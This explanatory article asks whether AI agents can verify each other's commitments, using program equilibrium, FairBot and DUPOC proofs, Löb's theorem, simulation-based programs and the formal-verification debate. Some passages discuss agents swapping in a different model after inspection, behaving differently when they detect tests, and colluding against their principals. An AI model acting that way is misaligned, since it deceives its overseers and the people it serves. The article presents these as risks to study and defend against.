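# Can AI agents verify each other's commitments at realistic scale?

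## What it means for one agent to verify another's commitment

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or moving files, with little human supervision. When companies let these agents deal with one another, the agents make promises, and each side wants a reason to believe the other's. People in that position rely on reputation, contracts and courts. A program can also read another's code before acting, and perhaps prove what that code will do, a possibility game theorists have studied since the early 2000s. The open question is whether this works for the large neural networks behind today's agents, not just for short programs.

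### A swap of datasets

Suppose companies A and B each own a dataset that the other wants. Their AI agents agree that at noon each will send its company's data to the other. Each company gains by receiving data and loses by giving its own away, since data is worth more while a competitor lacks it. The payoffs might look like this, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
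| **A sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends, A gets 3 by sending and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sending and 1 by withholding. A therefore does better by withholding whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both withhold and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had sent. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that a player's payoff must be highest for cheating a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual cheating, and lowest for being the one cheated. Here those payoffs are 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

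A promise alone does not help, because nothing the two agents write to each other before noon changes the numbers in the table, and an agent that plans to withhold its file has reason to promise to send it. If the companies expected to trade again next month, the fear of losing future swaps might keep them honest. A trusted middleman could also hold both files and release them together. The hard case is a single swap between strangers without a middleman.

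A and B lack a commitment, which is a promise about future behaviour that is fixed in advance and that the promiser cannot quietly drop. One way to model commitments is a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses the move. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits the idea to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied it in 2004. The simplest useful program sends the data if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and withholds it otherwise. If both companies submit this program, both get 3. If A submits any other program, B's program withholds and A gets at most 1. Neither company gains by changing its submission, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

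But adding a single comment to one program makes the two copies differ and the deal collapse, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Code that two companies wrote separately for their agents would never match. A practical program would have to respond to what the other program does and ignore how its text looks, so it would need a way to establish facts about behaviour.

### What a checked proof is

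Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must do, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are software in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs for the computer to check. The following example in Lean adapts one from *Proofs*, a chapter of an introductory course. It concerns the factorial function, which multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 up to a given number.

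```
def fact : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | k + 1 => (k + 1) * fact k

theorem fact_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < fact n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp [fact]
  | succ k ih => simp [fact]; omega
```

The first three lines are the program. They define the factorial of 0 as 1 and the factorial of k + 1 as (k + 1) times the factorial of k, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 24. The line that begins with "theorem" is the specification that the factorial of every natural number is greater than zero.

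The last three lines prove the theorem by induction. For 0, the result is 1, which is positive. For k + 1, the proof assumes that the result for k is positive (an assumption named "ih") and uses the fact that the product of two positive numbers is positive. The commands "simp" and "omega" do routine simplification and arithmetic. These two arguments cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. If a programmer changed the second line so that the factorial of 0 was 0, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject the proof.

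In the swap, A's agent can hand B's agent a proof of any length, and B can check it without trusting A. Lean passes every finished proof to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The proof's length matters little either, because nobody has to read it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a theorem whose original 129-page proof took mathematicians months to verify.

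B does have to trust the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything but that the proof does not check. Lean's reference manual has a procedure for proofs from people who may be trying to deceive, and it treats AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed the same way. The person who will rely on the proof writes the theorem statement in a safe environment, and a separate tool checks that the submitted proof proves that statement. So B should write the statement and A should supply the proof. Even then, B relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, the checking tool and its sandbox, and on having written the right statement. *Proofs* adds the compiler, the operating system, the firmware and the hardware to this list.

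The trusted base can still be far smaller than the proof. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their theory of program games in about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. Apart from an existing library of mathematical logic, the formalisation rests on ten definitions, which a sceptic can read in an afternoon.

### Code and weights

The three lines of the factorial function determine everything it does. Ordinary software is longer, but its text also contains a line for each thing the program will do, and a patient reader can find it. The same is true of the toy programs in program games.

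A learned agent's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set by training that determine what a neural network computes. DeepSeek's Prover-V2, an openly available model for writing proofs, has 671 billion of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The code around the weights is short and readable. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through layers of arithmetic, turns the result back into text, and carries out any command in that text, such as one to send a file.

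That readable code would be much the same in an honest agent and a cheating one, because the difference between them lies in the weights. The weights contain no line that reads "if B's file has arrived, send ours", and each number in them affects the response to many unrelated inputs. B therefore can't learn whether A's agent will send the data from a theorem that holds for the code with any weights, unless the code, rather than the network, decides whether to send it.

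The theory still covers learned agents. Duclaux and colleagues include model weights among the things that can serve as a player's program, along with software code, company bylaws and government constitutions. A network is an exactly defined mathematical function, so the statement "for every input of this kind, the output is the command to send" is either true or false. The hard parts are finding a proof and specifying exactly which inputs are "of this kind".

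### Four questions and a price

Suppose A lets B inspect its agent at eleven o'clock, and B's checks all succeed. Whether A's data will arrive at noon still depends on four separate questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

The question of *behaviour* is whether the inspected object has the property B checked for. B could run A's agent through a thousand mock swaps and count how often it sends. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a player judged only by test results can behave differently on every untested input, so testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a real swap from a test. A proof that the agent has the property would also cover the untested inputs.

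Verification also depends on *specification*, or whether the property being proved captures the promise. B might ask for a proof that A's agent will send a file of at least ten gigabytes within an hour of receiving B's file, but an agent that sends ten gigabytes of random noise in that time also has this property. The beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier, gives a simpler example of the same mistake. It first specifies an absolute value function by requiring only that the result is never negative, which a function that always returns 0 would satisfy. The guide fixes this by also requiring the result to equal either x or −x, so that only the absolute value qualifies. It is much less clear what extra clause would specify "the dataset we agreed on, complete and undoctored". De Moura, Lean's chief architect, thinks that AI will write proofs, code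 and even draft specifications, but that humans will still have to read a specification and confirm that it says what they meant. Two agents that settle a swap within an hour may have no human available to do this.

*Identity* is the question of whether the inspected object is the one that runs. It doesn't arise in a program game, because the submitted program makes the move under the rules. But real companies run their agents on their own servers, so A could show B an honest agent and then run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can replace their programs with others that look the same to the opponent but act differently, the stable outcomes of the program game (leaving aside strategies that randomise) are exactly those of the original game. In the swap, that means both companies withhold. To rule out such a replacement, B would need attestation, which is evidence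 from hardware or cryptography that a particular program or model is the one running.

The last question is *persistence*, whether the object will stay the same. Between eleven and noon, A might retrain the model or change the written instructions that steer it. B's proof would still be valid, but only for an agent that A no longer uses. If A had also promised never to resell B's data, that promise would have to hold for far longer than an hour, across many versions of the model.

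A successful swap raises each company's payoff from 1 to 3, so a company that must spend more than 2 on verification does better not to swap. A proof about a fixed program covers every swap the program makes, which spreads its cost over many deals. Identity checks, however, must be repeated on each run, and every update to the model may require a new proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that formal verification used to take experts years, which limited it to a few highly valued systems such as the operating-system kernel seL4, and that Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Those libraries are ordinary code, so the result is relevant to how much work proofs about programs take, but it leaves open how much work proofs about model weights would take.

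B can also accept less than certainty. Suppose that B's inspection always passes an honest agent and exposes a cheating one with probability *p*, in which case B withholds its data too. Cheating then gives A an average payoff of 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*, against 3 for honesty, so A does better by being honest once *p* is above one half. The required *p* rises with the gain from cheating. If taking B's data for nothing were worth 41 to A instead of 5, B would have to catch more than 95% of cheating agents. The relevant *p* is the probability of exposing the best-hidden cheat that A can build, which B may have no good way to estimate.

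There are three main views about whether agents like these can verify each other's commitments at realistic scale. The first is that mutual proof will become practical as AI systems make proofs easy enough to produce and exchange. The second is that proof will not reach learned agents, however easy it becomes for ordinary code. The third is that agents should verify something smaller than the whole agent, such as a short program that holds both datasets and releases them together. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, comes close to the third view for software in general. He expects engineers to build their systems around components they can verify, and he is not much reassured by claims that a whole system has been formally verified, because such systems can still have bugs.

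## The view that agents can cooperate by proving facts about each other's code

Two programs that read each other's code can both cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, even when different people wrote them in different languages, and no opponent can cheat either of them. People who think mutual proof will become practical start from this theorem and expect better provers and more readable agents to extend it from short programs to large ones. In the literature's terms, a player in the dataset swap "cooperates" by sending the file and "defects" by withholding it.

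### Cooperating only with a copy

CliqueBot is a program that sends its data only to an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee in the 1980s. Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and built a general theory around it. CliqueBot holds a template of its code with one gap, and it rebuilds its full text by putting a copy of the template into the gap. This lets it compare another program's text with its own without containing an endless series of copies of itself.

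A pair of CliqueBots stays in equilibrium because each withholds from any other program, and the same threat can support many other deals. Tennenholtz proved that, roughly, programs can hold in equilibrium any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself if the other player did its worst, which in the swap is 1. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Suppose A and B agree that A always sends and B sends with probability 0.8. A then expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and B expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. Each submits a program that plays its part if the other program has exactly the expected text, and withholds otherwise. Neither company gains by submitting a different program, because the other company's program would then withhold, leaving it with at most 1.

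The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these deals the companies will choose. If A's program is written for the even deal and B's for the lopsided one, neither text matches what the other program requires, and both withhold. A difference of one character has the same result. A company could give its program a list of other texts to accept, but somebody would have to examine every entry in advance, and an entry would no longer match once its owner released an update. Barasz and colleagues expect a world of CliqueBots to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

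### Cooperating on proof

Their alternative is FairBot, which sends if there is a proof that the other program will send to it, and otherwise withholds. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms apply to programs because one can encode any program or proof as a number, which turns a claim about what a program does into a claim about numbers.

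FairBot searches through proofs of every length, which no real computer could do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that stops at proofs of k characters. They call it DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". In outline:

```
def dupoc(k, opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent sends to dupoc(k)"):
        return SEND
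    return WITHHOLD
```

No opponent can cheat DUPOC as long as the axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements. DUPOC sends only after finding a proof that the other program sends, so whenever DUPOC sends, the other program does too. Against a program that always withholds, DUPOC finds no such proof at any budget, because the statement is false.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate once k is large enough. This result is harder to see, because each copy sends only if it first proves that the other sends, and the other is looking for the same kind of proof. Any such proof seems to need a proof about another proof, without end, in which case both searches would fail and both copies would withhold. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the program would do. Given around five minutes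 to discuss it, about 95% guessed that it would defect.

### Why the circle closes

The result rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let φ be any statement that Peano Arithmetic can express, and write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". The theorem is then:

> If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then Peano Arithmetic proves φ.

The condition □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Peano Arithmetic can prove this only for some statements, unless it is inconsistent. If it could prove the condition for every φ, Löb's theorem would make every statement provable, including false ones. For example, when φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the condition means that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. When two FairBots meet,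 the statement that they cooperate is one for which Peano Arithmetic can prove the condition.

Let P be "A's program sends" and Q be "B's program sends". Both programs are FairBots, but their code may differ in every line. The derivation in Barasz and colleagues has five steps.

```
1.  (□P → Q)  and  (□Q → P)
2.  (□P and □Q)  →  (P and Q)
3.  □(P and Q)   →  (□P and □Q)
4.  □(P and Q)   →  (P and Q)
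5.  P and Q
```

Step 1 comes from reading the two programs. B's program sends if P has a proof, so □P → Q, and A's program sends if Q has a proof, so □Q → P. Step 2 combines these implications, so if P and Q both have proofs, both programs send. Step 3 is true of any two statements, because adding one line to a proof of "P and Q" gives a proof of either one. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 and has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "P and Q". Löb's theorem then gives step 5. Peano Arithmetic proves that both programs send, so each program finds the proof it searches for and sends.

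The only odd part left in this argument is Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Here C stands for "P and Q". With Gödel's methods, we can build a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs send". In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C.

If Ψ has a proof, then so does the equivalent statement □Ψ → C. □Ψ also has a proof, because a recorded step-by-step check of Ψ's proof proves that Ψ's proof exists. Together these give a proof of C, so □Ψ → □C. Combining this with □C → C from step 4 gives □Ψ → C. That statement is equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof. Therefore □Ψ is true, and C follows. Because Ψ refers to itself, the argument avoids an infinite regress of proofs about proofs.

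Mutual withholding would have been equally consistent, and the programs avoid it only because they act on a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which sends by default and withholds if it proves that the other program will withhold. The same argument with the moves swapped shows that two CUPODs with a large budget both withhold, so the program that looks more generous does worse against a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues therefore advise human institutions to adopt the rule that they cooperate once they know the other side will, and to do so before opening their records to each other.

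The argument also tolerates some randomness, which matters for AI agents that act partly by chance. Suppose each program sends with probability q if it can prove that the other sends with probability at least q. Critch and colleagues show that, for q of at least one half and a large budget, both then send with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95. There are also ways to reach the same result without Löb's theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* discusses an agent that cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my partner cooperates". The comments include a proof that nobody can exploit this agent.

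### What a limited budget changes

Real agents can only search for proofs up to some length, so proving that they cooperate requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let φ[k] be a statement that depends on a length limit k, such as "DUPOC(k) sends to a copy of itself", and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k symbols". Suppose the proof system can show that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some number. Then, for all large enough k, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. DUPOC meets the condition because it is designed to send whenever a short enough proof exists.

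A large enough budget k suffices because the proof grows much more slowly than the budget. The argument is the same for every k except for the number k itself, which takes few digits to write. One trillion takes 40 binary digits and two trillion takes 41, so doubling the budget adds very little to the proof.

The theorem also needs a proof system in which a proof that another proof is valid is not much longer than the original. Critch and colleagues assumed that its length grows only in proportion to the original's. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that, in their own system, the length grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than k.

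*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem in July 2026, while auditing a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and Lean has since checked a version of the result. The result that copies of DUPOC cooperate still holds, but nobody has worked out how large the budget k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific agents and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest budget at which the agents cooperate. According to Levine, a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how large a budget is enough for cooperation, whereas the current theorem shows only that cooperation is possible.

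Finding the proof is a separate problem. DUPOC as defined tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 symbols. Barasz and colleagues conceded in 2014 that the computations might be intractably long, and that their theorems showed only that such cooperation was possible, not that it was practical. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a sensible search method could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary retail computer.

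### When two willing agents miss each other

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate if everything provable in some common system is provable in both of their systems, and the common system is strong enough to support Löb's argument and to prove that both systems extend it. The two sets of axioms may even contradict each other.

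Cooperation is easier to disrupt when agents set stricter conditions for it. FairBot sends to a program that always sends, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault because, in their view, a program that cooperates with everyone is more like a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay, than a trusting partner. Their PrudentBot therefore sends only if it can prove both that the opponent will send to PrudentBot and that the opponent would withhold from a program that always withholds. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but withholds from a program that always sends.

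PrudentBot has to look for its two proofs in different systems. Proving that a FairBot would withhold from a program that always withholds requires proving that the FairBot's search for a proof fails. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore makes that check in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. A variant that made both checks in the same system could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

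No fixed number of additional axioms guarantees cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents called WaitFairBot, which look for their proof only after assuming K layers of consistency. The agents in the class they study decide only by what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. Any such agent that defects against a program that always defects will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

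When proof budgets are limited, the length of a proof alone can cause the same failure. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD(10) against a program that always withholds. No proof about the opponent fits into ten characters, so CUPOD sends and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and withholds. A DUPOC makes the opposite error and withholds from an honest partner whose code is too tangled for it to analyse, so cooperation earns nothing unless it is what Critch and colleagues call "legible".

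An agent that fails to find a proof can still estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Levine points to logical induction, a 2016 method that gives something like a probability to statements not yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement as a stock whose price plays the role of the probability, and sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use this method to estimate how likely "the other agent will send" is, and revise the estimate while it keeps searching for a proof.

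### Running the other program instead

An agent can also learn what another program will do by running it. Two programs that do nothing else never finish, since A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a way to stop the regress. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the answer. With ε = 0.05, and adapting the Python in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, it looks like this:

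```
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return SEND
    return opponent(grounded_fair_bot)
```

When both companies use one of these programs, each run starts another until one draws a number below 0.05 and returns SEND. Every earlier run then copies that answer, so both companies send.

Suppose A submits a program that always withholds. With probability 0.05, B's program sends without running A's program, and A gets 5. Otherwise B's program runs A's program and copies its choice to withhold, so A gets 1. A's average is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, against 3 for submitting the same program as B. Withholding only part of the time also gets A less than 3. For example, a program that sends at random half the time averages about 2.34.

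Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the expected length is 1/0.05, or 20 nested runs, and nearly 5% of chains are longer than 60. A larger ε shortens the chain but gives more to an agent that always withholds. At ε = 0.3, the chain averages just over three runs, and such an agent earns 2.2. With these payoffs, mutual sending is no longer an equilibrium once ε exceeds one third.

Twenty nested calls to a four-line function take almost no time, but if the agent is a large model, each call is a full episode of inference. An agent that reads the contract, inspects a sample of the file and reasons for ten minutes before deciding would need more than three hours for 20 runs, which cannot go in parallel because each depends on the result of the run nested inside it. Since verification is worth at most 2 to each company, 20 runs are worthwhile only if each costs less than 0.1. B would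 also need A's weights, and the instructions and private information that A's agent will have at noon. A company might well refuse to give these to a competitor but still be willing to provide a proof.

Simulation works on any program that can be run, including a neural network, and requires no theorem about it. Levine notes that its proponents find it more robust than Löb's argument and "less mind-bending". Oesterheld argued that it needs less computation than a proof search. Critch and colleagues disagree, since a proof search that starts with the self-fulfilling hypotheses can avoid the loop that a simulation has to run. Companies may not have to agree on a method before they trade. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an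 equilibrium.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses how far the method extends. A more general version of Oesterheld's program can use any strategy for a repeated game, such as "do what the other player did last time". With probability ε the program acts as if it were in the first round, and otherwise it simulates the other player and treats the simulated move as the previous round. This fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations grows at each level. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth level has more than 600 on average. Cooper and colleagues generalise the program to handle more players. If all the programs can see the same stream of random numbers, the new version supports a full folk theorem. Without shared randomness, the set of equilibria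 is smaller, though still much wider than in Oesterheld's original, and no simulation-based program can reach everything in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Machine-checked versions

Most computer scientists guess wrong about even the simplest pair of proof-based programs, so the theory is a natural subject for proof assistants. Three Lean versions appeared in 2026. ModalAgents, a library by A. M. Berns, covers the programs of Barasz and colleagues, which search without any limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper, describes itself as the first Lean 4 formalisation of proof-based program games. It covers nine programs. Its AI pipeline turns a strategy described in ordinary language into a checked theorem, and it re-proved the results for 40 of the 45 possible pairings without help. Duclaux and colleagues then described their larger development as, to their knowledge,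 the first mechanisation of the theory with limited resources. Five of its six authors also wrote the workshop paper, so both claims to be first come from the same group.

The larger development settles what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. They conjectured that DUPOC would withhold and CUPOD would send. This would follow if the two programs had to make opposite moves, because DUPOC never sends when the other program withholds. The obvious reason to expect opposite moves is that the programs are mirror images, but the proof checker inside them does not treat the two moves symmetrically, so the argument has a gap.

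Duclaux and colleagues close it by designing a proof system with the missing symmetry. It has two symbols for the moves and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would send to a program that withholds, which is impossible. Both therefore fail, DUPOC withholds, and CUPOD sends. This holds in their system for every k, so a larger budget never lets CUPOD prove that DUPOC withholds. In the swap, CUPOD would get 0 and DUPOC would get 5.

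Formalising the theory also exposed a mistake by experts. Critch and colleagues had defined a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked "easy", they said that DIMCID and a program that always cooperates would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If DIMCID is going to defect, "if I cooperate" is false, which makes the conditional true, so the prediction that it will defect is self-fulfilling. In an earlier blog post, *OSGT is weird*, Critch had called for much more research on such surprises before people build many agents that can read and write code.

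PrudentBot poses a more serious problem for this view. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over, with the right parameters, to agents that can search only for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that must find both of its proofs within k symbols. Two copies of it cooperate only if the proof system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of about that length. Whether it can is an open problem in logic. If it can't, both copies withhold cooperation, and so do PrudentBot and DUPOC when they meet. Cooperation between copies of DUPOC does not depend on this problem.

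DUPOC also does well in populations of different programs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which those that earned more became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight programs. These runs assumed that the answer to the open problem is unfavorable to cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues regard these results partly as a warning, because agents that can cooperate with each other can also collude against the people they work for. Levine raises the same danger.

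Two other Lean projects drop the requirement that agents read each other's code. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* and Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* both prove that agents do at least as well by declaring cooperation as by declaring defection when every declaration passes through a verified wrapper. Both results assume a truthful source that confirms what each agent intends. They also concern Stag Hunts, games in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. In the swap, withholding is the best reply to a sender, so these theorems do not cover it.

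### The practical case

People who expect mutual proof to become practical would have A supply the proof about A's agent instead of having B search for it, because A wrote the agent, knows why it behaves as it does, and wants B to believe it. The computer scientist George Necula worked out this arrangement in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a visiting program may touch only certain parts of memory. A stranger who wants to run a program there sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still holds for the altered version, in which case that version is safe too. Necula and Peter Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network messages inside an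 operating system.

This division of labour removes most of the computation that makes DUPOC impractical, since checking a proof takes far less work than finding it. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) puts the size of a checker at about 300 lines of Python. The division also suits the circular case, because two FairBots need the same theorem, that both of them will send. One company can therefore write a single proof and pass it to the other, and each program can try that proof first. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) stresses, as Kleppmann does, that people can validate such proofs whatever the goals of the AI that produced them.

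The agents would also have to change, and optimists rely on incentives to bring this about. A DUPOC cooperates only with partners whose cooperation it can verify, so a company that wants to trade with DUPOCs has a reason to build an agent with a simple, provable decision rule. Critch and colleagues add that DUPOCs cooperate with agents that themselves reward legible cooperation, which could spread such cooperation through a population, but they leave the conditions for this as an open problem. The incentive works only if a legible agent can still do its job. A company that gives up much of its agent's ability to make the agent's cooperation provable may lose more than it gains from the trade.

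Tegmark's answer to this is to have neural networks write software. A network writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and the company deploys the program instead of the network. Tegmark calls this vericoding. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way. If so, the most capable systems would be the easiest to replace with readable code. Nobody has shown that the conjecture is true, and much of the optimists' case for large agents depends on it. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed a broader scheme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification. For the swap, the model would have to include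 the data, the network and the other company.

The last argument for this view is that proofs are getting easier to produce. The essay *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* predicted that AI systems would soon match people with doctorates at proving theorems, and would then quickly replace insecure software with proved software. The millions of lines of Lean that Claude wrote about Fermat's Last Theorem bear out the forecast about theorem proving. Tegmark reports that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% on a test set within a year. Optimists infer that a company will soon be able to attach a proof to every agent it sends out, provided that the part of the agent that keeps the promise is code.

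## The view that proof will not reach learned agents

Sceptics accept that two short programs can cooperate by proof, and they expect AI systems to keep getting better at finding proofs. Their doubts are about turning a learned agent's promise into a mathematical statement, and then showing that the statement still describes the agent when it acts. They think faster provers help little with either task.

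### Proofs apply to models

The fullest case for this view is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a response to *Provably safe systems* and to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to the world only as far as someone's model of the world is right. NASA's engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for bugs in the code, but did not cover the physics of the landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%.

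A correct model also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which Dickson thinks nobody can collect for the threats that matter. Google's researchers, for example, spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Nobody can write down the property to prove, either. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a rule against misinformation cannot just require authentic content.

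The dataset swap takes place inside computers, so it avoids much of the trouble with physics and biology. But the inputs to A's agent include everything it might read before noon, such as B's messages, web pages and notes from A's managers, and nobody can list these in advance. No proof about A's agent can show that the dataset is genuine, because that depends on the people it describes. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out a similar limit within software. A programmer can prove that a program always does what its specification requires, but not that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server.

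Optimists reply that a model can be inexact and still support a proof. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), asks only for a "sound overapproximation", meaning a model that allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. Such a model might show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Steve Omohundro, co-author of *Provably safe systems*, gives the example of a weight on an ideal spring. Its total energy never changes, so we can work out a limit on how far it travels without simulating its motion. Similarly, if a theorem showed that A's agent sends the file whatever it reads, nobody would need to predict what it will read.

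It is hard to get a sound bound that is also informative. "A will withhold with a probability of at most 100%" is sound but useless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the claim that useful bounds are feasible "risible" in a comment on Ammann's reply. The best counterexample in the debate is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers formally verified it in 2015, and American regulators have since adopted it. But the proof covers a simplified model in which aircraft follow their instructions and nothing breaks. ACAS X shows that proofs about models can be valuable in the physical world, but it doesn't refute Dickson's point about what they cover.

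The two sides barely disagree about verifying the network itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro doesn't expect to prove much about transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They plan to put a gatekeeper between the network and the world that allows an action only if the network supplies a proof that the action is safe. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares this to keeping uranium in a containment vessel. He now expects aligned AIs to use such tools to prove things to each other and form a coalition against rogue ones.

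The main dispute is over how much of an agent's work can pass through such a gate. Ammann excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. Dalrymple estimates that tasks with an exact specification and a single right answer generate 5 to 12% of GDP. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform ordinary software at the tasks machine learning does best, which would leave some work that no proof covers. An agent that haggles over a dataset in English does mostly this kind of work, although a proof may cover the final step of sending the file.

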